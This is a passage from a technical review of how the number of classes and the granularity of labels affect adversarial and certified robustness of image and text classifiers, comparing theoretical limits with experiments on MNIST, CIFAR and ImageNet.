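Dai and colleagues infer from the three-class results that robust training fits the training data less well when there are more classes, since earlier studies of two-class problems had found much smaller gaps. This evidence is weak because it compares different studies, and they did not train a two-class network under the same conditions. The budgets were also large (the usual l2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5). At the usual l-infinity budget, Yang and colleagues' network reached about 93% robust accuracy on its training images with all ten classes, so ten classes alone don't prevent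 a network from fitting its training data robustly.

Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 would be more informative. In their supplement, Dai and colleagues give lower bounds on the optimal loss for CIFAR-100 and report that larger conflicting groups again made no difference. But they include no trained CIFAR-100 network to compare with those bounds, so their results can't show whether the gap is larger with a hundred classes than with ten.

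### Why a limit for a finite dataset is optimistic

A linear program that uses only the training images will usually underestimate the loss on all possible images. The best classifier for the whole population has the same loss, on average, on a random sample as on the population. But the program can fit a different classifier to each sample, so its average loss will be equal or lower. With only one image per class, there will usually be no conflicts at all.

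Dai and colleagues' supplement shows this effect for the three MNIST digits. At a budget of 3, the optimal loss was 8.8% with 1,000 training images per class and 11.0% with the full training set. At a budget of 3.5, it rose from 22.8% to 25.9%. Nobody knows how much further it would rise with unlimited images. García Trillos and colleagues used samples of 100 images per class, so their estimates probably understate the optimal loss even more.

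This also makes finite datasets a poor guide to the effect of K at small budgets. Among the ten CIFAR-10 classes, deer has the smallest average distance from its images to the nearest training image of another class. That distance is 8.2, so a typical deer image has no conflicts until the budget reaches about 4.1. If no two images in a dataset are within 2ε of each other, the optimal loss is 0 for every labelling, even one that gives each image its own class.

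More data doesn't guarantee that estimates approach the true limit smoothly, either. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an example with three equally common classes and a perturbation budget of 1. Inputs from two of the classes can just be moved to a common point, while the third class is slightly too far away. The classifier can always get the third class right but has to guess between the other two, which gives a loss of 1/3. As the third class moves closer, the loss stays at 1/3 until its inputs can also be moved to that point, then jumps to 2/3, the value of 1 − 1/K for three classes. An estimate of where the classes lie can therefore be almost exact and still give half the true loss, at least when the budget is close to such a threshold.

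### Why a limit from a generator depends on the generator

A generator can supply unlimited images, which avoids the problem of small samples, but the resulting limit applies to the generator's images. Zhang and colleagues tested their version of the limit, which uses a separate generator for each class, on generated handwritten digits and on ten generated ImageNet classes reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. They also trained and attacked the classifiers on generated images, so that the limit and the classifiers' accuracy were based on the same data. The table shows robust accuracy for l2 attacks.

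| Budget | MNIST limit | MNIST, best network | ImageNet limit | ImageNet, best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 94.8% | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 83.5% | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 27.8% |

The ImageNet limit starts at 85% because the calculation assumes that the classifier mislabels at least 15% of unaltered images. A perturbation budget of 3 lowers the limit by only five points, while the best network's accuracy fell from 83.4% to 27.8%. The limit explains very little of the network's loss of accuracy.

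Zhang and colleagues estimated each generator's Lipschitz constant from 2,000 random neighbours of each of 1,000 latent vectors. Random neighbours will usually miss the steepest direction, so the estimated constant is too small and the limit too strict. With a better estimate, the gap would probably be larger.

They also have some evidence that the real limit is high. When they restricted the attacks to images that the generators could produce, the networks did much better and came fairly close to the theoretical limit on ImageNet. Any accuracy that holds against restricted attacks is possible in principle against unrestricted ones, because a classifier could make the same mistakes on generated images and be right everywhere else. However, restricted attacks are hard to optimise, so some of the apparent robustness may come from searches that missed adversarial images.

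The choice of generator can change the limit substantially. A single generator for all ten MNIST digits had an estimated Lipschitz constant of 27, compared with about 8 to 10 for separate generators of digits 0 to 4. Zhang and colleagues report that, with the larger constant, the 2018 theorem gives no usable limit for budgets below 3.

That is true of the theorem's simplified formula, but the full sum still gives a limit. At a budget of 3, the latent distance is 3/27, or 0.11, and

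$$10\,\big[\Phi(1.28+0.11)-0.9\big]\approx 0.18.$$

If the classifier uses all ten labels equally often, at least 18% of the single generator's images would have a radius of 3 or less, so at most 82% could keep their labels. The limit from the separate generators is 97.2%. The two limits count slightly different things, but the main reason for the difference is probably that a single smooth generator has to produce images that fall between digits.

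### Estimates that put the ceiling lower

A more recent estimate suggests that networks are already close to the limit. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) start from the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier when the classes overlap. They argue that requiring robustness spreads each image's label over all the pictures within the perturbation budget, which makes the classes overlap more. For CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 2/255, they calculate that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified accuracy. The best result in 2023 was 62.84%.

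Zhang and Sun's calculation requires the probability of every possible image, which they estimate with kernel density estimation. This method places a small bump of probability around each known image and adds up the bumps. In 3,072 dimensions, the width of the bumps strongly affects how much the classes overlap. The images don't overlap at this budget, since Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are at least 0.21 apart, about 27 times the budget. Zhang and Sun reply that photographs lose information, and that human annotators disagreed on the labels of over a third of the CIFAR-10 images they checked.

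Results from adversarial training make the 67.49% ceiling hard to believe. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at the usual budget of 8/255. If the ceiling were right, at least 6% of the test images could be changed by no more than 2/255 to fool this network, and AutoAttack would have missed those changes even though its budget was four times as large.

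Zhang and Sun also derive a formula in which K works in the opposite direction. They use a strict definition that counts an image as lost if its correct label is at all uncertain. For a Bayes error β, the share of lost images is then at least

$$\frac{K}{K-1}\,\beta.$$

The factor is 2 for two classes, 1.11 for ten and 1.01 for a hundred, so the formula becomes less demanding as classes are added. But more classes don't necessarily help, because β itself can rise with K. When K classes are equally likely for an image, the best guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K.

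The 73.71% result came from a study of how robust accuracy grows with network size, training data and computing power. All three helped, as did better artificial training images, but the fitted trend levelled off below perfect accuracy. People also failed to recognise many of the altered images that the network got wrong. Some changes within the standard budget apparently make an image unrecognisable, so those errors shouldn't count against the network. The same budget may make more images unrecognisable in CIFAR-100, because telling a boy from a man takes finer detail than telling a cat from a truck, but the study covered only CIFAR-10.

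## Experiments that vary the number of classes

The most direct way to test whether the number of classes affects robustness is to train the same kind of network on different numbers of classes and attack each one. Three groups have deliberately done this, and all three found that robustness fell as they added classes, but none of them changed the number of classes without also changing something else.

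### The first n labels of a dataset

Ke Sun, Zhanxing Zhu and Zhouchen Lin ran the earliest of the three experiments in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*. They trained undefended networks on labels 0 to n of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, repeatedly raising n so that each training set contained the one before it. They attacked the networks with FGSM, FGSM with a random first step, PGD, and the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack.

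They scored each network only on the test images it had labelled correctly before the attack. This removes most of the penalty for having a harder task, but it probably also makes any effect of the number of classes harder to detect. A network is most likely to mislabel images close to a boundary, so a network with more classes tends to have more of these fragile images excluded from its score.

Robustness still showed an "apparent downtrend" on all three datasets, though Sun and colleagues acknowledge some random variation. They plot the results without giving numbers, so it's hard to say how big the drop was. They attribute it to more complicated decision boundaries but didn't measure that complexity.

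The order in which classes are added may explain some of the drop. CIFAR-10's list starts with airplane and automobile. Bird, deer and frog, the three classes that Dai and colleagues found hardest to separate robustly, come third, fifth and seventh. With another order, the drop might come earlier or later.

The amount of data also grew with n, and in a separate experiment in the same paper, Sun and colleagues found that this can affect robustness by itself. They trained networks on increasingly large parts of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing pictures), then added images from a generator. As the data grew, robustness first fell and later rose, with the rise starting last on CIFAR-10. So in the range where more data lowers robustness, the extra images that come with extra classes could lower it even if the number of classes had no effect.

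### Two to ten digits

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Honglin Li, Yifei Fan and colleagues tried to account for the amount of training data. They trained two sets of nine MNIST classifiers, with the first in each set trained on the digits 0 and 1 and the last on all ten. One set used every available image of each digit, so the total number of images grew about fivefold. The other held the total at 10,000 images, so the number per digit fell as digits were added.

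Robustness fell with K in both versions. The total number of images didn't grow in the second, and the number per digit didn't shrink in the first, so neither change can explain both drops. Each drop could still have been caused by a different data effect, but an effect of the classes themselves is a more natural explanation.

Li and colleagues chose MNIST partly because a network can label ten digits about as accurately as two, which makes it easier to keep accuracy on unperturbed images steady as the number of classes changes. They saw a similar trend with two classifiers whose class scores don't have to add up to 1, so the trend doesn't depend on the standard output layer.

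The main weakness is the attack, which was single-step FGSM. Li and colleagues picked a weak attack deliberately, because a strong one could push every undefended classifier's accuracy so low that no contrast would remain. But FGSM may treat two classes and ten classes differently, in two ways that work against each other:

- With two classes, raising the loss means heading for the only other class. With ten, the step is a compromise between nine wrong labels, so it can miss the easiest one. This makes the ten-class network look more robust than it is.
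- A large step can overshoot and leave the image in a more or less arbitrary place. A two-class network will still give the right label there about half of the time, and a ten-class network about a tenth of the time. This makes the ten-class network look more fragile.

The accuracy curves can't show which of these is bigger. The order in which the digits were added is also a problem, because the first two, 0 and 1, look nothing alike, and the last, 9, is in both of the pairs that Dai and colleagues found hardest (4/9 and 7/9).

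### A hundred to a thousand kinds of photograph

Hu and colleagues reported the largest test in an appendix to their 2023 paper on certified training. They shuffled the 1,000 ImageNet classes, took the first 100, then the first 200, and so on up to all 1,000. On each set they trained one LiResNet with their EMMA loss to give predictions certified against perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 1, and another with ordinary training for comparison.

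The ordinary network's clean accuracy differed by only 10% between 100 and 1,000 classes, while the robust network's clean and certified accuracy both fell by 30%.

This design avoids two of the earlier problems, because the random order keeps the hardest classes from systematically coming last and a certificate doesn't depend on how good an attack is. But clean accuracy also fell, which changes what the result means, since certified accuracy counts only images the network labels correctly. The ordinary network shows that the architecture can tell a thousand classes apart almost as well as a hundred, but doing so under the constraints of robust training became much harder.

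Hu and colleagues suggest that the network has to learn a margin of 2ε between every pair of regions with different labels, and that having more regions makes it harder to push all of the boundaries away from the data. I expect that too little distance between images is the smaller part of this problem.

Two 224 × 224 colour images that differ by 0.1 at every value are 39 apart in l2 distance, while the margin 2ε is 2. The difficulty more likely lies in learning where the boundaries should go.

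It's also unclear whether "30%" means percentage points or a share of the starting value. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) lists a LiResNet with 18.8% clean and 14.2% certified accuracy on all 1,000 classes at the same budget. If the 2023 network had similar accuracy on 1,000 classes, a loss of 30 points would mean that it started at about 49% clean and 44% certified, and that the certified share of its correct labels fell from about 91% to 76%. A loss of 30% of its starting accuracy would mean that it started at about 27% clean and 20% certified, and that adding classes lowered its accuracy but left the certified share of its correct labels at about 76%.

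### The same certified network on 400 and 1,000 classes

*LipNeXt* introduces a certified network and scales it to a billion parameters and more. To save computing time, the paper compares different sizes on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, but it also trains one of those sizes on all 1,000. We can therefore compare networks of the same size at K = 400 and K = 1,000, although the paper wasn't testing the effect of K. The budget is again 1 in l2.

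| Network width | Classes (K) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified share of correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 400 | 51.7% | 30.0% | 58% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 40.2% | 21.1% | 52% |
| 1,024 | 400 | 40.5% | 22.9% | 57% |

With the same network, going from 400 classes to 1,000 lowered certified accuracy by 8.9 points. The narrower network in the last row has about a sixteenth as many parameters. Its clean accuracy on 400 classes is almost the same as the wide network's on 1,000, and their certified accuracies differ by only 1.8 points.

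Most of the 8.9-point loss disappears when clean accuracy is equal. This comparison is also imperfect, because the two networks differ so much in size. But it suggests that a network of fixed size runs short of capacity as classes are added, and that this explains a good part of the apparent effect of K on robustness.

### Undefended networks on 100 and 1,000 classes

A more striking drop appears in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* by Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025). To study whether robust networks resemble one another, they used the same architectures and training recipe on ImageNet and on a 100-class subset of it. The table shows their networks with ordinary training, under an l2 attack with a budget of 0.25. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

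| Network | Clean accuracy, 100 → 1,000 classes | Robust accuracy | Share of correct labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0% → 75.8% | 45.9% → 26.0% | 58% → 34% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 80.5% → 77.0% | 51.4% → 29.4% | 64% → 38% |
| DenseNet-161 | 83.3% → 77.4% | 57.5% → 28.8% | 69% → 37% |
| VGG-16 | 82.5% → 73.7% | 41.4% → 10.9% | 50% → 15% |

The first two networks lost 20 and 22 percentage points of robust accuracy, although their clean accuracy hardly changed. This is some of the best evidence that having more classes is associated with lower robustness even when the network performs well on the harder task.

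These results still call for caution because the networks' training also differed. The recipe makes 90 passes through the training data, so a network with a tenth of the data gets about a tenth as many updates. Klabunde and colleagues also used another group's 1,000-class networks where available, but trained the 100-class ones themselves.

The results for adversarially trained networks are harder to interpret. When the budget for both training and attack was 0.25, the ResNet-50 did better with 100 classes (73.6%) than with 1,000 (67.4%). At a budget of 3, it did better with 1,000 classes (59.5%) than with 100 (47.5%). This reversal is poor evidence that more classes can help, because the attack lowered the 1,000-class network's accuracy by 6.7 points at a budget of 0.25 but by only 3.4 points at a budget of 3. Unless the stronger training worked remarkably well, the attack at the larger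 budget was probably too weak or used a smaller budget than the one listed.

### Text classifiers and networks that learn classes in stages

None of the other recent comparisons isolates the effect of the number of classes. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) tests the same image-compression defences on Imagenette, which has ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000. With effective defences, accuracy stayed almost constant under attack on Imagenette and fell more noticeably on ImageNet, but accuracy before the attack was also much lower on ImageNet.

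Text classifiers often have many classes, so they could help test whether the number of classes affects robustness. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) uses three datasets of user requests, with 64, 77 and 150 classes. Its attacks insert keywords from a wrong class into a sentence or replace existing words with them. But the number of wrong classes sampled for each true class also rises across the datasets, from one to two to three. Because the attack and the data both change with the number of classes, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

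*To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2020) directly tests the effect of the number of classes in text classification. It uses the same documents with two sets of labels: six broad topics, and 20 narrower ones made by dividing those six. On average, 75% of attacks on the six-topic classifier succeeded in getting politics documents classified as one of the other five topics.

In class-incremental learning, which looks even closer to the ideal experiment, a network learns a few classes at a time, usually with little or no access to the earlier data. In *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2023) split CIFAR-100 into ten groups of ten classes, adversarially trained a network on one group after another, and measured accuracy at each step.

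Accuracy fell as classes were added, mainly because the network forgot the old ones. With plain adversarial training and no stored images, the final network had 8.1% clean accuracy and 4.7% robust accuracy. It recognised none of the first group of classes and little besides the last group. Even the most robust method, which stored 2,000 old images, reached only 14.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. By the last step, it had about 22 stored images for each old class, compared with 500 training images for each new one.

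Cho and colleagues also describe how adding new classes can make a network forget old ones faster. An attack on an image of a new class often works by raising the score of an old class, and training then pushes that old score down. A network that trains on all of its classes together wouldn't have the same problem. *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (2025) describes research on robustness in class-incremental learning as at an early stage.

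### What else changed

The table lists what else could have affected robustness in the three deliberate experiments.

| Possible cause | Sun and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images per class | roughly constant | roughly constant in one version, down to a fifth in the other | roughly constant |
| Total training data | grows with K | grows in one version, fixed in the other | grows about tenfold |
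| Clean accuracy | scores count only images first labelled correctly | meant to be similar for every K | falls by 30% |
| Similarity of added classes | fixed order of labels | fixed order, with 9 last | random order, but close pairs become more common |
| Attack strength | four attacks | one weak attack | no attack; depends on how tight the proof is |
| Model capacity | fixed design | fixed design | fixed design |

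Similarity is the hardest of these to separate from K, even with a random order. In a random set of 100 ImageNet classes, each class has about a 10% chance of having its closest relative in the set. The chance rises to 40% with 400 classes and 100% with all 1,000. Adding classes therefore tends to bring a class's nearest rival closer. Someone who believes the boundary-counting argument would call this the effect of K, while someone who thinks closeness is what matters would call it a confound, even if they agreed on every measurement.

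Another problem is that each added class also adds test images, which can change the average robust accuracy. If two classes each have a robust accuracy of 80% and a third is added with 35%, the average drops to 65% even though accuracy on the first two hasn't changed.

### The drops are larger than the theory's slow decline

Fawzi and colleagues' limit on the median radius nearly halves as the number of classes rises from two to ten, the range of the MNIST experiments, but falls by only a fifth from 100 to 1,000. The much larger drops on ImageNet aren't directly comparable, because they are drops in accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget, and accuracy can change much faster or slower than the median radius.

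Suppose the radii of a set of images are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2. With a budget of 1, half of the images survive. If every radius shrinks by a fifth, the largest is 0.96 and none survive. If the radii are instead spread evenly between 0 and 2, the same shrinkage lowers the surviving share only from 50% to 37.5%.

The full sum in the theorem allows a fairer comparison because it limits the share of images that can keep their labels at any budget. In Klabunde and colleagues' results, the ResNet-50 kept 58% of its correct labels with 100 classes and only 34% with 1,000. At the budget where the limit for 100 equal classes is also 58%, the limit for 1,000 is about 51%. The billion-parameter network in *LipNeXt* also started at 58%, with 400 classes. Moving to 1,000 classes would lower the limit from 58% to about 55%, and the network fell to 52%.

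The certified network lost about twice as much robustness as the decline in the limit would predict, and the undefended network lost more than three times as much. This is consistent with the theorem, because a classifier below the limit can lose robustness at any rate. But the limit declines too slowly to explain drops this large by itself, so something else, such as the way the networks learn, must also contribute.

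### An experiment that would isolate K

A better experiment would train networks on the same ten classes plus varying numbers of others, and measure robustness only on test images from those ten. That way, the average couldn't change just because an added class was less robust. For each number of added classes, the experiment would use several random choices of which classes to add and several training runs.

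Adding classes must change the number of images per class, the total number of images, or both, because the total is the number of classes times the images per class. A small grid of experiments can control for each in turn. Comparing 10 classes of 1,000 images each with 100 classes of 100 images each keeps the total fixed, while comparing them with 100 classes of 1,000 images each keeps the number per class fixed. Relabelling the same images, as Qian and colleagues do, avoids this problem but tests the effect of finer labels.

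An experiment could separate the effect of the number of classes from that of their similarity by training with the classes most similar to each of the ten from the start, then adding only less similar ones. If the radii kept falling, the number of classes would have an effect beyond the similarity of the nearest class. If the radii stayed level, the drops in the earlier experiments would probably be due to more similar classes, scarcer data or limited capacity.

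The networks should also get the same number of training updates, and the experimenter should widen them as K grows until clean accuracy on the ten classes is equal. Ideally, the experimenter would search for the smallest successful change to each image and report the full distribution of these sizes, since accuracy at a single perturbation budget can hide or exaggerate a shift. The search has to try every wrong label, which AutoAttack's targeted attacks don't do when K is above ten.

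Part of the effect of the number of classes can be measured without retraining, by deleting the scores of some classes from a network trained on 1,000 classes and measuring the radii again. For images that keep their labels, any increase comes only from having fewer competing classes. Training a new network without the deleted classes and measuring the same images would then show how much of the effect comes from learning.

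## Whether finer labels help or harm on the same task

Relabelling the same images and asking every network the same coarse question avoids most of the problems of experiments that add new categories. Two groups have made such a comparison, and they got opposite results. Qian and colleagues found that networks trained with fewer labels were harder to fool, while Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, found that networks trained with more labels were. (This is a different Li from the one who led the MNIST experiments with two to ten digits.)

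Merging a trained network's labels never shrinks a radius, but both groups trained a new network for each set of labels, so this rule didn't determine the result in advance.

### One question, two to ten labels

Qian and colleagues took one CIFAR-10 class as the target, say dog, and trained nine ResNet-18 networks adversarially against l2 perturbations. The simplest had the labels "dog" and "other", the next had "dog", "cat" and "other", and so on up to all ten classes. They scored every network only on whether a picture showed a dog. They repeated this with 20 random orderings of the classes, so the result doesn't depend on one easy or hard target.

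Robust accuracy fell as the number of labels rose. Reducing the labels from ten to six improved it only a little, and most of the gain came from going down to four or two. With ordinary training, accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly with more labels. So the extra labels contained useful information, but it didn't make the adversarially trained networks more robust.

Part of the effect may come from how the networks choose an answer. A network with two labels predicts "dog" only if it gives dog a probability above 50%. A network with ten labels predicts "dog" whenever dog has the highest probability, for example 40% against 30% for cat and 30% for deer. An attack can therefore push the ten-label network into predicting "dog" more easily, and this error is possible on the nine tenths of test images that are not dogs. If all test images count equally, a network that always predicted "other"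 would score 90%, and no attack could lower that.

### Ten binary networks in place of one

If two-label networks are more robust, a set of them might make a better ten-class classifier. Qian and colleagues built such a classifier, ROBIN, by training a separate network for each class to tell it from the rest. Each network trains on its own adversarial examples, and ROBIN predicts the class whose network gives the highest score. The table compares ROBIN with a single ten-class network on CIFAR-10 under a ten-step PGD attack.

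| Network | Norm | Clean accuracy, single → ROBIN | Robust accuracy, single → ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | l2 | 74.3% → 75.8% | 47.5% → 55.5% |
| Small convolutional network | l-infinity | 63.3% → 58.5% | 30.6% → 33.8% |
| ResNet-18 | l2 | 89.0% → 86.9% | 61.7% → 63.6% |
| ResNet-18 | l-infinity | 76.6% → 80.5% | 43.7% → 44.8% |
| ResNet-50 | l2 | 90.6% → 88.3% | 61.4% → 63.7% |
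| ResNet-50 | l-infinity | 80.7% → 84.7% | 44.4% → 46.1% |

The two ResNets gained only one to two points. ResNet-18 gained about two points in either norm when TRADES replaced standard adversarial training, and half a point or less with MART, another variant.

Gains this small could partly be chance. An appendix lists another single ResNet-18, apparently trained in the same way, that scored 62.9% instead of 61.7% under the l2 attack. Compared with that network, ROBIN's gain would be 0.7 points instead of 1.9. The appendix also gives the l2 budget for these results as 1.0, but the main text gives 0.5. Different scaling of the pixel values might explain the discrepancy.

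ROBIN also needs ten times as many networks, and would need a hundred for CIFAR-100. Qian and colleagues argue that size alone doesn't make a classifier more robust, since ResNet-50 does no better than ResNet-18 in the l2 rows. But they didn't compare ROBIN with ten adversarially trained ten-class networks that vote, which would be a fairer comparison.

They attribute the gain to the binary networks being weak in different directions. To fool ROBIN, an attacker must either overturn one network completely or partly mislead at least two. On ResNet-18, the gradient of the correct class's network had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with that of the best-aligned other network, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Attacking all ten networks together was only a little more effective than attacking them one at a time (63.6% robust accuracy against 67.4%).

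A design that needs less compute uses one network to decide between animals and objects, and a second to pick the exact class within the chosen group. An attack succeeds if it fools either network, and under simple attacks on both, the design was less robust than a single ten-class network.

Qian and colleagues tested ROBIN only with PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and nobody seems to have published a test of it under AutoAttack. The closest later test is in Philippon and Gagné's *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023). Their method also combines binary networks, but each one splits the ten classes into two mixed groups, and the ensemble predicts the class that best fits their full set of outputs. An earlier defence of this kind reported 57.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but other researchers cut that to under 5% by attacking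 the binary outputs directly.

That defence shared layers between its binary networks. With 16 fully separate networks and no adversarial training, Philippon and Gagné measured 26.4% accuracy under their strongest l-infinity attack, at a budget of 0.031. An ensemble of 16 ordinary ten-class networks fell almost to zero, so the binary tasks helped where extra networks alone did not. When Philippon and Gagné gave each binary network its own adversarial training, as ROBIN does, accuracy was 42% to 44%. This is close to ROBIN's 44.8% at nearly the same budget, but a single adversarially trained ResNet-18 also reached 43.7%.

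Their results also show that measured accuracy can depend heavily on the details of the attack. Their 16 networks had 41.1% accuracy under PGD at first, but only 26.4% when they changed PGD to return the last perturbation that had fooled the network instead of the one it ended on. If a better attack lowered ROBIN's accuracy by even a few points, that would eliminate its advantage on ResNets.

### Why coarse labels can lead to averaged features

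Li and colleagues start from a simple model in which the data form k clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster has a centre μ_j of length √d, at right angles to all the other centres. An input is a centre plus random noise. The clusters form two groups of comparable size, and the task is to name the group an input comes from.

They prove that gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps) finds a fragile solution if it sees only the two group labels. The network has two layers, and its units use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Starting from very small weights, every unit that votes for a group soon responds to all of that group's clusters. Each cluster then pushes the unit's weights by about the same amount, so the weights end up proportional to the sum of the centres. Up to scale, the trained network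 is close to

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j\cdot x\Big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in J_-}\mu_j\cdot x\Big),$$

where J₊ and J₋ are the two groups and a positive value means the first. Li and colleagues call this feature averaging.

To fool this network, an attacker can subtract a little of every centre in the input's own group and add a little of every centre in the other. At a cluster's centre, a fraction 1/k of each is enough to make the two terms equal. The k small steps are at right angles, so their total length is only

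$$\sqrt{k}\cdot\frac{\sqrt d}{k}=\sqrt{\frac dk}.$$

With ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, this is 17.5. The centres are 78.4 apart, so the best possible classifier could withstand changes of up to about 39, half that distance.

If each cluster has its own training label, gradient descent gives each cluster its own units instead. Adding small amounts of the other clusters' centres to an input then has little effect. Merging the cluster labels into two groups gives a classifier with a radius on the order of √d, about √k times larger than with coarse training labels. A network trained on coarse labels could in principle reach the same radius, but gradient descent doesn't find that solution.

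Fine labels don't guarantee robustness either. Li and colleagues describe a network with one output per cluster that labels nearly every input correctly but is still fragile, because each output adds the centres of all the clusters in its group to its own cluster's centre. The benefit of fine labels therefore depends on which accurate network training produces.

The theorem assumes that the number of dimensions grows at least as fast as k¹⁰. For ten clusters, that suggests ten billion dimensions, far more than the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image. The effect still appeared in simulations with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions. Averaging persisted when Li and colleagues raised the number of training examples from 1,000 to 50,000, and when the centres were only roughly at right angles. But it depended on a small learning rate and small starting weights, which many practical networks don't have.

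Li and colleagues also tested real images, using ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch with ordinary training. The tasks were to tell whether an MNIST digit was odd or even, and whether a CIFAR-10 image belonged to the first five classes or the last five. On both tasks, networks trained with ten labels were more robust to l2 and l-infinity PGD attacks than networks trained with two. Li and colleagues plot these results without a table, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The gain probably matters only at small perturbation budgets, because undefended CIFAR-10 networks usually lose nearly all of their accuracy at standard budgets. For example, Philippon and Gagné's single ten-class network kept 0.7% accuracy under PGD.

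Finer labels have also improved robustness to natural distribution shift, which involves no attacker. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found that wildlife classifiers were more robust to photographs from new cameras after pre-training on ImageNet with its 1,000 labels than with those labels merged into 232 or fewer. The amount of pre-training data mattered more than the number of labels.

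### What might explain the disagreement

The two studies differ in at least three ways that could matter.

| | Qian and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training on real images | adversarial | ordinary |
| Coarse question | one class against nine | five classes against five |
| How fine outputs give a coarse answer | highest score | sum of scores |
| More robust network | fewer labels | more labels |

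The difference in training method is the best-supported explanation for the conflicting results. When Li and colleagues used adversarial training with coarse labels on their simulated clusters, the network partly separated the features that ordinary training averages. It became much more robust, though still slightly less so than a network trained ordinarily with fine labels. Adversarial training can therefore provide much of the benefit of fine labels. This explains why the advantage of fine labels might shrink in Qian and colleagues' experiment, but not why it would reverse.

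The reversal needs some cost of fine labels that is specific to adversarial training. One candidate comes from a formula in Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, which concerns accuracy without attacks. Let p be the probability that a network gives to an image's correct fine label, and P the total it gives to all the labels in that image's coarse group. The usual training loss then splits into two parts:

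$$-\log p \;=\; -\log P \;+\; \log\frac{P}{p}.$$

The loss on fine labels is the sum of the loss on the coarse question and a penalty for confusing labels within the same coarse group. In adversarial training, the attacker tries to raise this sum. Suppose the question is "dog or not" and the image shows a cat. One perturbation would leave the network with 20% for cat, 70% for airplane and 10% for dog. Another would leave 30% for cat, 60% for dog and 10% for the rest. The first gives the larger fine-label loss (1.61 against 1.20), so the fine-label network trains on it, even though "not dog" still gets 90%. A two-label network would train on the second, which matters at test time because it changes the answer to "dog".

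This would make fine labels a distraction under adversarial training, at least for the nine tenths of images outside the target class. For dogs, the second part of the loss is zero. But this is a conjecture, and neither study measured which changes its networks trained on.

The choice of groups may matter too. Ten classes have 45 pairs. If the coarse task is to tell one class from the other nine, only 9 of those pairs lie on opposite sides, so most of the boundaries a ten-label network learns don't affect the answer. If the task is to tell five classes from the other five, 25 pairs lie on opposite sides. Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 split also puts cats and dogs on opposite sides, and automobiles and trucks, so the coarse task includes telling these similar classes apart.

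Pirovano and colleagues found that this kind of overlap matters for clean accuracy, though nobody has shown the same for robustness. In small networks, fine labels consistently helped when the task mixed the categories, such as separating cats and trucks from dogs and cars. They never helped with separating animals from vehicles, where the boundary between cats and dogs is irrelevant. When the overlap was intermediate, fine labels helped only if training data were scarce.

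Two facts suggest that the grouping isn't the whole explanation. First, Qian and colleagues' ordinary networks gained a little clean accuracy from fine labels even on the one-against-nine question. Second, in Li and colleagues' model, an averaging network has the same radius, √(d/k), whether the groups are five and five or one and nine, because the attacker still takes k equal steps. Their theorem doesn't cover groups this uneven, so gradient descent might not produce an averaging network there, but if it did, fine labels could help just as much.

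The effect of the rule for merging outputs is harder to judge. Li and colleagues add up the probabilities in each group in their theory, but add up the raw scores in their robustness experiments. In the idealised ten-cluster model, adding raw scores loses most of the benefit of fine labels. An attacker can lower the correct cluster's score by 1/6 and raise each of the five opposing scores by 1/6, which takes a change of size √(d/6), or 22.6. The averaging network withstands slightly less, 17.5, while the same fine-label network would withstand 39 if the highest score decided. So the merging rule probably didn't create the advantage of fine labels, and may have hidden some of it.

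Summing raw scores could also have weakened the attack. The sums can differ by large amounts, and when they do, the usual loss becomes nearly flat and gives PGD only a small gradient to follow. AutoAttack includes a version of PGD whose loss doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, but Li and colleagues didn't use it.

Testing with an attack that ignores merged labels can greatly overstate a network's robustness. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, gave each class a spare label for altered images and converted the spare labels back to the real ones at test time. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, report that such a network had 58.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Many of AutoAttack's changes only moved an image to its own class's spare label, which still counted as correct. When Yu and colleagues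 pushed images away from both the real and spare labels, robust accuracy fell to 29.52%.

Qian and colleagues nearly ran the experiment that would separate these explanations. For one version of their two-stage classifier, they adversarially trained a network to tell CIFAR-10's first five classes from its last five, the same task that Li and colleagues used. They also had an adversarially trained ten-class network, but they didn't merge its labels into the same two groups and compare the two networks. If the ten-class network had been more robust on that task, the grouping would be the likelier cause of the disagreement. If the two-class network had been more robust, the likelier cause would be the training method.

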